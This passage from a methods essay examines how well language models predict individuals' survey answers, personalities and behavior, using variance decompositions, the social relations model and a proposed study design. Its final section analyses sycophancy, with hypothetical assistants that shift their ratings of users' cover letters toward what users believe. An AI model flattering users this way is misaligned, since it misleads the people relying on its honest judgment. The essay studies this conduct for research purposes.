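| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

Without a profile, each model gave the same answers for all 1,000 participants, so those correlations don't reflect any knowledge of individuals or even of groups. GPT-5.1 still reached a correlation of 0.58 this way, and adding the profile raised it by only 0.03.

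The profile helped Llama-3.1-70B much more, but that doesn't prove the model learned much about the participants. Asking it to answer as a described person may have made its answers more typical of people in general. Giving the model someone else's profile would test this, since a gain that comes from the request should remain with the wrong profile. Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the profile than without it, which is a clear failure because a good predictor can ignore information that doesn't help.

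### Do models exaggerate the differences between groups?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and two Llama models, 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B. Given only demographic facts about real survey participants, the models predicted their answers to 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in answers that a group difference explained:

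share explained by groups = variance between groups ÷ total variance

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated these links more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

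A predictor that used the same information perfectly could also produce these shares, so they don't prove exaggeration. Suppose demographic facts explain 15% of the variation in people's actual attitudes to gender roles, with political views accounting for 10 of those 15 points. The best predictions from those facts would vary only by that 15%, so political views would explain 67% of the variation in the predictions. In the example with Ana and Dev, group membership explains 50% of the variation in the true answers and 100% of the variation in the best predictions based on it.

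Chen and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the gaps between groups when it gave a single answer for each person. The typical gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. For example, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but the model's answers for them differed by 74 points.

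This is better evidence than a share of variance, but asking for a single answer can inflate the gap between groups even if the model's beliefs are correct. If 52% of one group and 48% of another agree with a statement, the most likely answer is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second, so a 4-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the probability of each answer and averaging those probabilities within each group.

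The same problem affects the study by Suchecki and Florès, in which answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini varied between profiles two to three times as much as the profiles justified. The answers exaggerated the differences between groups, but it is less certain that the models' underlying beliefs did, because repeated runs with the same profile gave nearly the same answer. This would happen if the models were reporting whatever they thought most likely.

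Chen and colleagues have firmer evidence that the models' beliefs about groups were inaccurate. They built a lookup table that predicts each person will give the most common answer among real people with similar demographics, and tested it on other participants. In the American survey, the table and the best language model were both right 58.9% of the time, and a simple statistical model was right 62.2% of the time. In the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and no language model exceeded 28%.

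The models' probabilities for each answer also scored slightly worse than the table's, though the table had the advantage of thousands of real answers to the same questions. The comparison still shows that the models made poor use of the demographics, but not whether they exaggerated the differences between groups or got them wrong in some other way.

Models sometimes ignore group differences. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 on the answers of 100 World Values Survey participants. On half of the questions, the models generated arguments for the same side whatever the person's demographics. In one case, the model predicted that a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education would strongly disagree that university matters more for boys than for girls, but he had agreed.

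Yu and colleagues blame training that rewards models for widely accepted values. That explanation fits this example, but they didn't compare models with and without such training.

The two sets of results are compatible, since a model can give everyone the same answer on some questions and divide people too sharply on others. A share of variance can't be calculated when the answers don't vary, so it would miss the first problem. An average over many questions could hide both problems, because exaggerated gaps on some questions could offset missing gaps on others.

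### Metrics that the best predictor would fail

Zhong and colleagues interpret a homogenization rate above 50% as evidence of group stereotyping. They chose 50% because, about half the time, a random member of a person's group is closer to the group's typical answers than that person is.

But another member of the group is the wrong comparison for a predictor. Someone who knows only a person's demographics should predict the group's typical answers. Almost no real person's answers are that typical, so the homogenization rate would be nearly 100%. In their results, Qwen2.5-72B had both the highest rate and the highest correlation with people's answers. They call this a paradox, but good predictions from a demographic profile should score high on both.

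Applied to the four people in the first table, the usual metrics give these results:

| Predictions | Spread (true spread 1.41) | Share explained by groups (true share 50%) | Homogenization rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 0 | none | 0% | 2 |
| Group averages | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Exaggerated group difference | 2 | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Differences within groups only | 1 | 0% | 50% | 1 |

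The group averages are the best predictions available from group membership, but they have the worst homogenization rate. The exaggerated predictions have a rate of 0% because they overshoot the group averages by as much as the people differ from them.

Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the participants' group labels 10,000 times and found that five models had higher homogenization rates with the real labels than with shuffled ones. This shows that the models' answers depended on demographics in roughly the right way, as a good predictor's would. A more useful result is that groups were further apart in five models' answers than in people's own. The best average predictions would not exaggerate the distances between groups, but asking for single answers may also have contributed to this.

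A lower homogenization rate isn't necessarily better. All seven models had lower rates after reading the conversations, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversation preserves individuality better than a profile. But GPT-5 had written the users' side of the conversations from the same demographic profiles. Any personal detail it added was invented, so the models couldn't have learned from it what the real participant thought. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, and its correlation with people's answers also fell, from 0.61 to 0.56, so its answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's.

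The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from another dataset. For three of four models, answers based on the conversations were again farther from the group averages than answers based on a profile. However, this check did not test whether the answers were right about the people in the conversations.

Peng and colleagues propose similar tests for digital twins. Their twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins with full profiles also answered more like the model without a profile (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than like the people they simulated (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins depart too little from the underlying model.

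The best predictor would usually fail this test too. If its correlation with the truth is r and people's answers have a spread of s, its predictions have a spread of rs around the average and its errors have a spread of s√(1 − r²). Its predictions are therefore typically closer to the average than to people's actual answers whenever r is below 0.71. At a correlation of 0.20, their typical distance from the average would be about a fifth of that from the actual answers, whereas for the twins the ratio was more than two-thirds.

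If anything, the twins departed too far from the underlying model, given how little they knew. This comparison is rough because some of the 0.175 may come from random variation in the answers or a shift in their average.

Greater variety in a model's predictions isn't evidence that it knows individuals, either. When Chen and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, about 10% of the Claude models' predictions in the American survey changed, compared with 1–3% between identical runs. This variation makes people in the same group look different from one another for reasons unrelated to them.

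### People at the extremes

In a 2026 study, Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model read the Facebook posts of 125 people and completed a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of them. These are older models, and the researchers noted that newer ones might do better.

When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error for openness was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 26% smaller than the error of 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a large reference population. But if scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error 29% smaller than drawing at random. Gemma and Llama had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

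GPT-4's error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half, and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Even the best predictions lose some accuracy at the extremes, but GPT-4 lost accuracy only at the low end. Half of the users scored 4.25 or more on openness, so a model that rated nearly everyone as open would be accurate for the most open users and inaccurate for the least open.

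Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's true trait scores and asked them to complete the questionnaire accordingly, so missing information could no longer explain answers near the average. GPT-4 mostly succeeded for extraversion and neuroticism, including at the extremes, but did so less consistently for the other traits. The small models often stayed too close to typical answers at one end of the scale or the other. Their trouble with extreme users was therefore at least partly a failure to use the information they had.

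### Comparisons that would reveal a fault

To find out whether a model's predictions vary too little, a researcher can sort people by the model's predictions instead of their true scores. If the model predicts 4 for one set of people and 2 for another, their true averages should also differ by 2 points. The general formula is:

slope = correlation × true spread ÷ predicted spread

Predictions with the best spread have a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means the predictions vary too little given the information the model has, and a slope below 1 means they vary too much. In the example, the group averages have a slope of 1 and the exaggerated predictions have a slope of 0.5.

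Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated a slope in the opposite direction by regressing the models' errors on the true answers. The slope was negative throughout, so models guessed too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high ones. Even the best predictor would have a negative slope, r² − 1, so the sign alone doesn't show a fault.

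They also adjusted the twins' answers on a personality questionnaire to match the distribution of human answers. This lowered the correlations across people on individual questions for every model they adjusted, meaning the adjusted answers reflected differences between people less accurately.

The best way to test whether a model knows individuals is to compare people within a group. A researcher can check whether the model's predictions track the differences between people with the same demographics, or replace one person's record with that of someone else in the group. If the model still predicts the first person just as accurately, it was using only what the two people have in common. Using a random stranger's record instead is less informative, because the stranger may differ from the first person in age, education and politics, and a model that knows only groups would then pass the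 test.

Zhang and Ma came close to this by varying how much information they gave newer models about each person. They tested DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 Plus and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a personality questionnaire. Correlations across people on individual questions were higher with full records than with demographics alone, so these models did use information about individuals.

The relevance of earlier answers mattered more than their number. A smaller set closely related to personality worked almost as well as the full record, and occasionally better. In a separate set of 17 tasks, mostly about reasoning errors and decisions, most correlations across people were below 0.30. On about half of those tasks, the correlations were no higher than chance could explain.

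## Separating the judge, the person judged and the pair

Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that Ana will talk to it openly. The assistant may expect openness from every user. Or Ana may be open with everyone, in which case any assistant would probably have made the same prediction. Or she may be unusually open with this assistant, and the assistant has detected this. Cronbach's method can't distinguish these cases because it compares one judge's predictions across targets and items. The social relations model usually compares several judges on one trait at a time. Kenny and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s, according to Kenny (2021).

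### Splitting a table of ratings

The model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = mean + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect + error

The mean is the average of all the ratings. A judge's perceiver effect is how far that judge's ratings are, on average, above or below the mean. A person's target effect is how far everyone's ratings of that person are, on average, above or below the mean. The relationship effect is how far one judge's rating of one target differs from what the other two effects would predict. Here "target effect" describes the ratings themselves, whether or not they are right, whereas in Cronbach's analysis it meant a model's average error about a person.

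Suppose Models A, B and C have each talked to Ana, Ben and Cy, and each model rates from 0 to 10 how openly each user talks to it.

| Ratings | Ana | Ben | Cy | Model's average | Perceiver effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| User's average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | |
| Target effect | +1 | 0 | −1 | | |

The mean is 5. Model A's ratings average 6, so its perceiver effect is +1. Ana's ratings also average 6, so her target effect is +1. Together these predict that Model A will rate Ana 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. It rated her 8, which leaves a remainder of +1. The same subtraction in every cell gives:

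| Remainders | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Model B | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Model C | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Model B gave everyone a 5 but still has a remainder of −1 for Ana, because the models on average rate her higher than that. A nonzero remainder can therefore arise when a model fails to detect something about a person that the other models detect, so it doesn't show that the model singled that person out.

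Researchers judge the importance of each effect by how much it varies. The squared perceiver effects, target effects and remainders each average 0.67, so each accounts for a third of the total variance of 2. Kenny calls the perceiver share "assimilation", the target share "consensus" and the relationship share "uniqueness".

Those thirds describe these nine ratings only. If the models and users are samples from larger groups, averaging three ratings doesn't fully cancel the remainders, so the researcher has to correct for them. The squared remainders add up to 6, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives an estimated variance of 1.5. The remainders add a third of that, 0.5, to the variance of the models' averages. Those averages (6, 5 and 4) have a sample variance of 1, which leaves 0.5 for real differences between models. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the users. The estimated shares are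 20% for perceivers, 20% for targets and 60% for the remainder.

### Relationship or error?

With one rating per pair, the remainder is the relationship effect plus error. Model A may see Ana as especially open, or it may have produced an 8 by chance. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, show that nothing in a single set of ratings can separate the two. The researcher needs a second measurement. Suppose it comes out like this:

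| Second run | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The averages, perceiver effects and target effects are the same as before. But the remainders are now +1, 0 and −1 for Model A, −1, +1 and 0 for Model B, and 0, −1 and +1 for Model C. Their correlation with the first set is zero, so the first remainders look like error. If the second run had repeated the first exactly, the first remainders would look like stable relationship effects. In general, the covariance between the two sets of remainders estimates the relationship variance, and the remaining variance is error.

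Exact repetition is weak evidence when the judge is a language model, though. A model with its randomness turned off may give the same answer to the same prompt every time, including any quirk the wording produces. Repeats should therefore vary the wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats different versions of a prompt as repeated measurements of one quantity, each with its own distortion. Nestler and colleagues use several items, such as nervous, calm and relaxed, to measure one trait.

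Stability also depends on the interval between measurements. In a 1989 study by Park and Judd, people met for an hour on four consecutive days. From one day to the next, the target effects in their ratings correlated 0.98 and the relationship effects 0.76. Kenny (2021) reports that the stability of the relationship effect averaged only 0.27 across three studies of first impressions. An AI system's impression of someone may last from one prompt to the next but disappear after another conversation.

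### Who has to judge whom

If the judges and targets belong to the same group, such as a team of agents, each member can rate all the others. This is called a round-robin design, and n members produce n(n − 1) ratings.

Since nobody rates itself, each agent rates a slightly different set of targets, and simple averages mislead. Nestler and colleagues give invented ratings of nervousness from a group of four. The first person's ratings of the others average 3, while the mean of all ratings is 2.58, an apparent perceiver effect of 0.42. However, the others rate this person low, at an average of 2, and that low-rated person is missing from the set that he or she rated. The correction is:

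perceiver effect = [(n − 1)² × gap in ratings given + (n − 1) × gap in ratings received] ÷ [n(n − 2)]

Each gap is an average minus the mean of all ratings. Here the gaps are 0.42 and −0.58, and the perceiver effect is 0.25.

Assistants and their users form two separate groups, so a block design suits them better. Every model rates every user, as in the example, and the plain averages are comparable as long as no cell is empty. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three judge models rated the behavior of 25 models, but none rated models from its own provider. That rule guards against favoritism, but it leaves some cells empty, so each judge's average covers a different set of models.

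Ratings from one model can't separate target effects from relationship effects, even if it judges many users. Model A rated the three users 8, 5 and 5, which puts Ana 2 points above its average and the others 1 point below. In the full table, those differences split into target effects of +1, 0 and −1 and remainders of +1, −1 and 0. Model A's ratings alone fit equally well with target effects of +2, −1 and −1 and no relationship effects. A thousand more runs of Model A would reduce the error but would not resolve this ambiguity.

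Matšenas and colleagues had one system score the personalities of 33 people, so their correlations show how accurate that system was but not whether another would have judged the same people differently. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) had several models rate the same people but scored each model separately. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. Splitting the ratings into effects of the judge, the person judged and the pair would show whether the models disagreed with one another or shared a mistaken picture of the same people, two problems that need different remedies.

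The opposite arrangement, in which each user has a personal assistant that nobody else uses, makes the same problem worse, because a high rating could come from the assistant, the user or the pair.

### What counts as one perceiver

Kenny points out that the effects have no meaning until the researcher defines the class of perceivers and the class of targets. A model that expects a lot of openness compared with other models from the same developer may expect little compared with models in general.

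Each person is obviously one perceiver, but it is less clear what counts as one perceiver when a language model can run as thousands of copies with different instructions and memories. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, treats prompts, models and runs as separate sources of variation. A prompt may make all ratings harsher without changing the order of the answers, or it may change the order. The tutorial treats models as a random sample if the conclusion is about competent models in general, and as fixed if it is only about the particular models used.

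For judgments of users, a sensible way to decide what counts as one perceiver is to ask what would stay the same in deployment. Rerunning a system with the same instructions and memory, or rewording the question, gives a repeated measurement of the same perceiver. A copy that remembers different conversations with Ana is a different perceiver, because it has different evidence and she may treat it differently. A new version of a model should count as a new perceiver until someone shows that its ratings match the old one's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, accordingly tests both severity (another name for the perceiver effect) and stability across versions.

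Using several copies of one model as judges can't replace using a variety of models. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025), observer agents with assigned roles such as friend or coworker talked to a language model and rated its personality. Averaging five to seven observers gave the most reliable ratings. But observers that all run on the same model share its blind spots, so adding more of them makes the average steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Their agreement would also inflate the target effect, which is supposed to reflect what different judges see in the same person.

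### Accuracy at each level

The true values can be split in the same way, as long as they can differ from pair to pair. For example, independent raters could read the conversations and score how openly each user actually talked to each model.

| Actual openness | Ana | Ben | Cy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Model A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| With Model B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| With Model C | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
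| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Kenny (2021) defines a type of accuracy for each part of the model:

| Type | What it compares | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation accuracy | The average rating and the average behavior | 5 and 5, no error |
| Perceiver accuracy | How a judge sees people in general, and how people generally behave with that judge | Correlation −1 |
| Generalized accuracy | How judges in general see a target, and how the target generally behaves | Correlation 1 |
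| Dyadic accuracy | What is particular to the pair in the rating, and what is particular to it in the behavior | Correlation 0 |

The models' ratings perfectly rank the users by how open they are in general. They are wrong about which models users are more open with, because Model A predicts the most openness and gets the least. They also fail to identify which users are unusually open or guarded with a particular model. The correlation between all nine ratings and the nine true values is exactly 0, because the accuracy about users and the error about models cancel out. Someone who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the models had judged nothing accurately.

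If the criterion is Ana's personality questionnaire, it stays the same whichever model judges her. The criterion therefore has no relationship effect, and dyadic accuracy is undefined. The digital twin studies used criteria of this kind, so they could test whether a model judges Ana accurately, but not whether it accurately judges how she behaves with that particular model. Adding more models would not have made this second test possible.

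### What people achieve

Kenny counts three studies that applied the social relations model to accuracy with observed behavior as the truth. In the first, from 1993, strangers judged one another's extraversion, and generalized accuracy was 0.56. In the second, fraternity members played a competitive game, and generalized accuracy was 0.43 for competitiveness and 0.63 for extraversion. The third compared 10-year-old boys' views of one another's aggressiveness with an hour of observed play and found a generalized accuracy of 0.56. None of the three found dyadic or perceiver accuracy.

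Kenny writes that the missing dyadic accuracy was a surprise, because William Swann had argued in 1984 that people should be especially good at predicting how others behave with them, which is what they need to know. The studies may have been too insensitive to detect it. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If relationship effects in both judgments and behavior were only as stable as those in first impressions (0.27), a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.08. Kenny also cites indirect evidence that some dyadic accuracy exists.

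People form individual impressions of one another. According to Kenny, uniqueness accounts for 42% of the variance in ratings of traits and 57% of the variance in liking. When church members rated how far they would want to emulate one another spiritually, relationship effects explained 60% of the variance and target effects 27%, even though one might expect members to agree on whom to emulate. A large relationship effect in a model's ratings would therefore be normal by human standards, and it wouldn't be evidence of insight.

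Generalized accuracy also overstates how accurate an individual judge is, because it uses what judges see in common and leaves out each one's peculiarities. If target effects make up 30% of the variance in ratings, a generalized accuracy of 0.56 implies that a single rating correlates about 0.56 × √0.30 = 0.31 with how the target generally behaves. Kenny's estimate for a single perceiver is 0.32, which is like being right 66% of the time when guessing would be right 50% of the time. A fair comparison with one language model would use the single-perceiver correlation.

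### Knowing what others think of you

Meta-accuracy is knowing what others believe about oneself. To measure it, a researcher could ask each user how useful they find each model and ask each model to predict those ratings. Generalized meta-accuracy is the correlation, across models, between the average rating a model receives and the average rating it predicts. Dyadic meta-accuracy is how well a model predicts which users find it especially useful or useless, after accounting for its average rating and each user's tendency to rate every model high or low.

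*Do People Know How Others View Them?* (Kenny and DePaulo, 1993) reviewed eight studies with 569 people. The settings ranged from mock job interviews and imaginary dates to student housing where people had lived together for months.

| Average correlation | Generalized meta-accuracy | Dyadic meta-accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Liking | 0.47 | 0.18 |

People knew roughly what impression they made overall but had little idea who saw them differently. One reason is that they assumed everyone saw them the same way. Perceiver effects explained 55% of the variance in people's guesses about how others saw their traits, but only 26% of the variance in their own ratings of others' traits.

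Kenny and DePaulo argue that people mostly infer what others think of them from their view of themselves, not from others' reactions. For example, socially anxious people generally expected to make a bad impression. In the two studies with the relevant data, others did judge them more harshly, so they could have been right without noticing anything about the person in front of them. Similarly, a language model trained on many complaints that chatbots are wordy could correctly predict that users will find it wordy, without being able to tell what a particular user thinks.

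Reciprocity is a separate matter, because two parties can share a view of each other that is wrong on both sides. Generalized reciprocity is the correlation between people's perceiver and target effects, for instance whether those who like others are well liked. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects in a pair. A simple comparison of A's rating of B with B's rating of A mixes them:

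covariance of the two ratings = 2 × covariance of perceiver and target effects + covariance of the two relationship effects

This assumes that the two errors are independent. Early studies had found surprisingly little evidence that liking is mutual. In 1980, Kenny and William Nasby separated the levels and found substantial reciprocity within pairs, while the correlation between liking people and being likable averaged close to zero.

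*Agent Sociodrama* (2026) has produced suitable data on AI agents. In each of 150 simulated episodes, five agents held attitudes toward one another, giving 20 directed attitudes that could change over nine rounds. The study reports averages and an overall measure of reciprocity but does not separate general friendliness from what is particular to a pair.

### The social accuracy model

The social relations model estimates how accurate judgments are in general. It doesn't identify the most accurate judge. Jeremy Biesanz's social accuracy model does, by using many items at once and letting accuracy itself vary between perceivers, targets and pairs. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, write it out. In slightly simpler notation, for perceiver p, target t and item i:

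rating(p,t,i) = b₀ + b₁ × average(i) + b₂ × [truth(t,i) − average(i)] + error

Here average(i) is the average true answer to the item. The weight b₁ is normative accuracy, which shows how closely the ratings follow the profile of a typical person. The weight b₂ is distinctive accuracy, which shows how closely they follow this target's departures from that profile. Each weight then splits much as a rating does:

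b₂(p,t) = overall level + perceiver part + target part + pair part

A model with a high perceiver part is better than others at judging how people differ. A user with a high target part is easy for most models to judge accurately.

In the earlier example of Models S and D, subtracting the average from the truth changes only one weight. The normative accuracy of Model D, whose predictions were all too high by the same amount, goes from 0 to 1, which is easier to interpret.

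*Accurate First Impressions Leave a Lasting Impression* (Human, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2012) provides a human benchmark. In the study, 113 students met classmates one at a time for two or three minutes and rated them on 24 items. Normative accuracy was 0.90 and distinctive accuracy was 0.10. If a student's self-rating on an item was one point above the average, classmates rated that student about a tenth of a point higher. The researchers also added the perceivers' own departures from the average to the model and found a weight of 0.10 for assumed similarity, so students projected their own departures onto classmates about as strongly as they detected the classmates' real ones. Distinctive accuracy was small but useful, since students who had seen a classmate more accurately liked that classmate more at the end of the semester and had spent more time with them.

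A distinctive accuracy of 0.10 is better than it sounds. Distinctive accuracy is the weight of a judge's predictions on the truth, and when the predictions have the spread that minimizes squared error, it equals the square of their correlation with the truth. A judge with a correlation of 0.32 would then score 0.10. But exaggerating the differences between people also raises the score, so researchers should report the correlation and the squared error along with it.

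Normative accuracy has a different weakness because most people describe themselves in flattering terms, which makes the typical profile a desirable one too. *Who Did I Swipe On?* (Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson, 2025) found a correlation of 0.94 between the average self-description of 180 online daters and the desirability of the traits. A judge who thinks well of everybody will therefore look knowledgeable about typical people. To correct for this, Tissera and colleagues have other students rate how desirable each trait is and add those ratings to the equation, which then estimates positivity separately.

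Instructions might also shift the balance between the two kinds of accuracy. Based on an earlier model of Kenny's, *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* predicts that people who try to be accurate will see more of what is distinctive about a person and less of what is typical. Testing this prediction on a language model would take one extra sentence in the prompt.

### How far studies of language models have gone

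No published study appears to have used either model to split language models' judgments of people, though several have come close. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses nearly the same arithmetic to divide ratings into subject, rater, interaction and error, but its subjects are AI systems, and it measures how reliably human and AI raters can tell good systems from bad. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had many models rate the same personas repeatedly and checked how well they agreed with one another and with people. A written persona has no behavior of its own, so that design can measure consensus but not accuracy about a real person.

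Other papers mention the social relations model or apply it to people. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites it as a reason to think that an agent's messages depend on its particular partner, but doesn't estimate the model's effects. *Investigating Role of Big Five Personality Traits in Audio-Visual Rapport Estimation* (2024) calculates these effects from the rapport that 32 people felt with one another, to help a program estimate rapport.

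### A proposed test for AI judges

The following design is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It uses six models from different developers and 100 users. Each user has three ten-minute conversations with each model, in random order over several weeks. That is three hours of talking per user and 1,800 conversations in total. Each model judges the user from their first conversation, and its judgments are checked against how the user behaves with it in the other two.

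To prompt revealing behavior, the model asks about a recent setback, gives advice and makes a small factual mistake in every conversation. Coders who haven't seen the predictions then score how much the user disclosed, whether the user took the advice and whether the user corrected the mistake. With two later conversations, the researcher can separate stable relationship effects in the behavior from chance.

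After the first conversation, each model makes three sets of predictions:

- the user's answers to 24 questions about opinions and personality, half of them reverse-worded
- the user's behavior in the later conversations with that model
- the user's rating of the model, for meta-accuracy

The judge answers each question under two wordings, with two fresh runs of each. The 24 questions alone produce 57,600 predictions, which take few resources compared with the users' time. The copies that hold the later conversations must not see the predictions, because they could then act in ways that make them come true.

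The users answer the 24 questions twice, two weeks apart, and a friend of each user answers the personality questions about that user. This gives the researcher a retest correlation and a second criterion.

To find out where any dyadic accuracy comes from, each model could also read the other models' first conversations and predict how the user will behave with those models. If Model B reads Ana's conversation with Model A and predicts her behavior with Model A as well as Model A does, the accuracy comes from information in the transcript that any capable reader could use. If all the models predict poorly from one model's transcripts, that model probably failed to draw out relevant evidence.

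The analysis of behavior uses the social relations model to estimate the shares of variance and the four types of accuracy. The analysis of the questionnaire uses the social accuracy model to estimate each AI model's normative and distinctive accuracy, with desirability ratings and the AI model's own answers as extra predictors. The baseline is the average answer of the other users. As a further control, the AI models repeat the task with the conversation of a different user who has the same demographics.

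A hundred users are enough for a useful estimate of generalized accuracy. A correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63, or somewhat wider after correcting for unreliable measures. Perceiver accuracy, however, is a correlation across only six models, so it would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. With so few models, it makes more sense to treat them as fixed and describe each one.

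Finding out which users the models judge most accurately would take many more people. An earlier study of 73 students reported that attractive people were easier to judge accurately, but Tissera and colleagues failed to confirm this with a sample of 547. If 18 conversations per person is too many, the questionnaire part can use fewer. Jiwa and colleagues had 196 judges each rate 30 of 180 dating profiles, so every profile still got about 33 ratings. Reducing the behavioral part in the same way would lose pairs, which are needed to measure dyadic accuracy.

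For agents that deal with one another, a round robin replaces the block design. Groups of five agents, each running on a different model, interact in pairs, and every agent predicts what each partner will do next. Nestler and colleagues warn that estimates can be poor with only a few small groups, such as 15 groups of five, but a researcher can run hundreds of groups of agents. The researcher should wipe the agents' memories between groups so that interactions in one group don't affect the next. If all five agents run on the same model, any perceiver effects will reflect their assigned roles and histories, and the results will apply only to that model.

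## Which components matter for sycophancy

Suppose Ana shows an assistant her cover letter, hoping to hear that it's good. A sycophantic assistant usually forms a belief about what she thinks or wants to hear, then shifts its verdict toward that belief. Cronbach's components describe only the first step. An assistant can know exactly what Ana thinks of her letter and still give an honest opinion of it.

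Different beliefs lead to different kinds of sycophancy. An assistant needs differential accuracy to mirror Ana's own opinions, because it has to know where she differs from other users. To praise everyone's work, it only needs to assume that users in general want approval or are usually right. Overestimating how much they want approval or how often they are right is an elevation error. An assistant that knows only that Ana is a student may rely on a group stereotype and offer her the opinions it associates with students.

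### How knowing the user better can make answers worse

The truth and bias model, which the psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny published in 2011, estimates how strongly a judgment follows the truth and how strongly it follows something else. For an assistant's answers, the something else is the user's view:

answer − average truth = d + t × (truth − average truth) + b × (user's view − average view) + error

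Here d is the average amount by which the answers are too high. West and Kenny call t the truth force and b the bias force. An accurate and independent assistant would have d = 0, t = 1 and b = 0.

Suppose four users each ask for a rating of a cover letter from 0 to 10, and experts have supplied the true quality. The last three columns show the ratings three sycophantic assistants gave.

| | True quality | User's view | Adds 1 for everyone | Goes halfway to the user's view | Goes halfway to the average view |
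|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Cy | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Dev | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| d | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth force, t | – | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias force, b | – | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | – | – | 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

All three assistants overrate the letters by 1 point on average, so comparing only the averages wouldn't distinguish them. The last two adjust their ratings equally far toward what they think the user believes, but the one that knows each user's view perfectly gives worse ratings than the one that has no information about individuals and assumes everyone holds the average view, 7.

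The same thing happens when an assistant's knowledge is only partial. If its estimates of users' views correlate r with the real views and have the spread that minimizes squared error, they rise by an average of r² points for each one-point rise in the real views. An assistant that shifts its answers halfway toward its estimates then has a bias force of 0.5 × r². This is 0.32 at a correlation of 0.8 but only 0.02 at a correlation of 0.2, which most tests would miss. Better memory could therefore increase mirroring sixteenfold even if the assistant still shifts halfway toward its estimates. A low score on a test of mirroring may mean only that the model estimates its users' views poorly.

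A positive bias force is sometimes justified, because an assistant that is unsure about a fact should give some weight to a well-informed user's opinion, just as it should to any other well-informed person's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated opinion is the main cause of sycophantic answers, while the user's claimed expertise has a negligible effect. That is hard to explain if the models were treating opinions as evidence, since an expert's opinion should then count for more. However, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites experiments in which a source's authority did affect how easily models gave way. It also compares how models respond to the same claim when it is attributed to the user, a friend, a written source or another AI, which is a good way to test whether the user's opinion gets special treatment.

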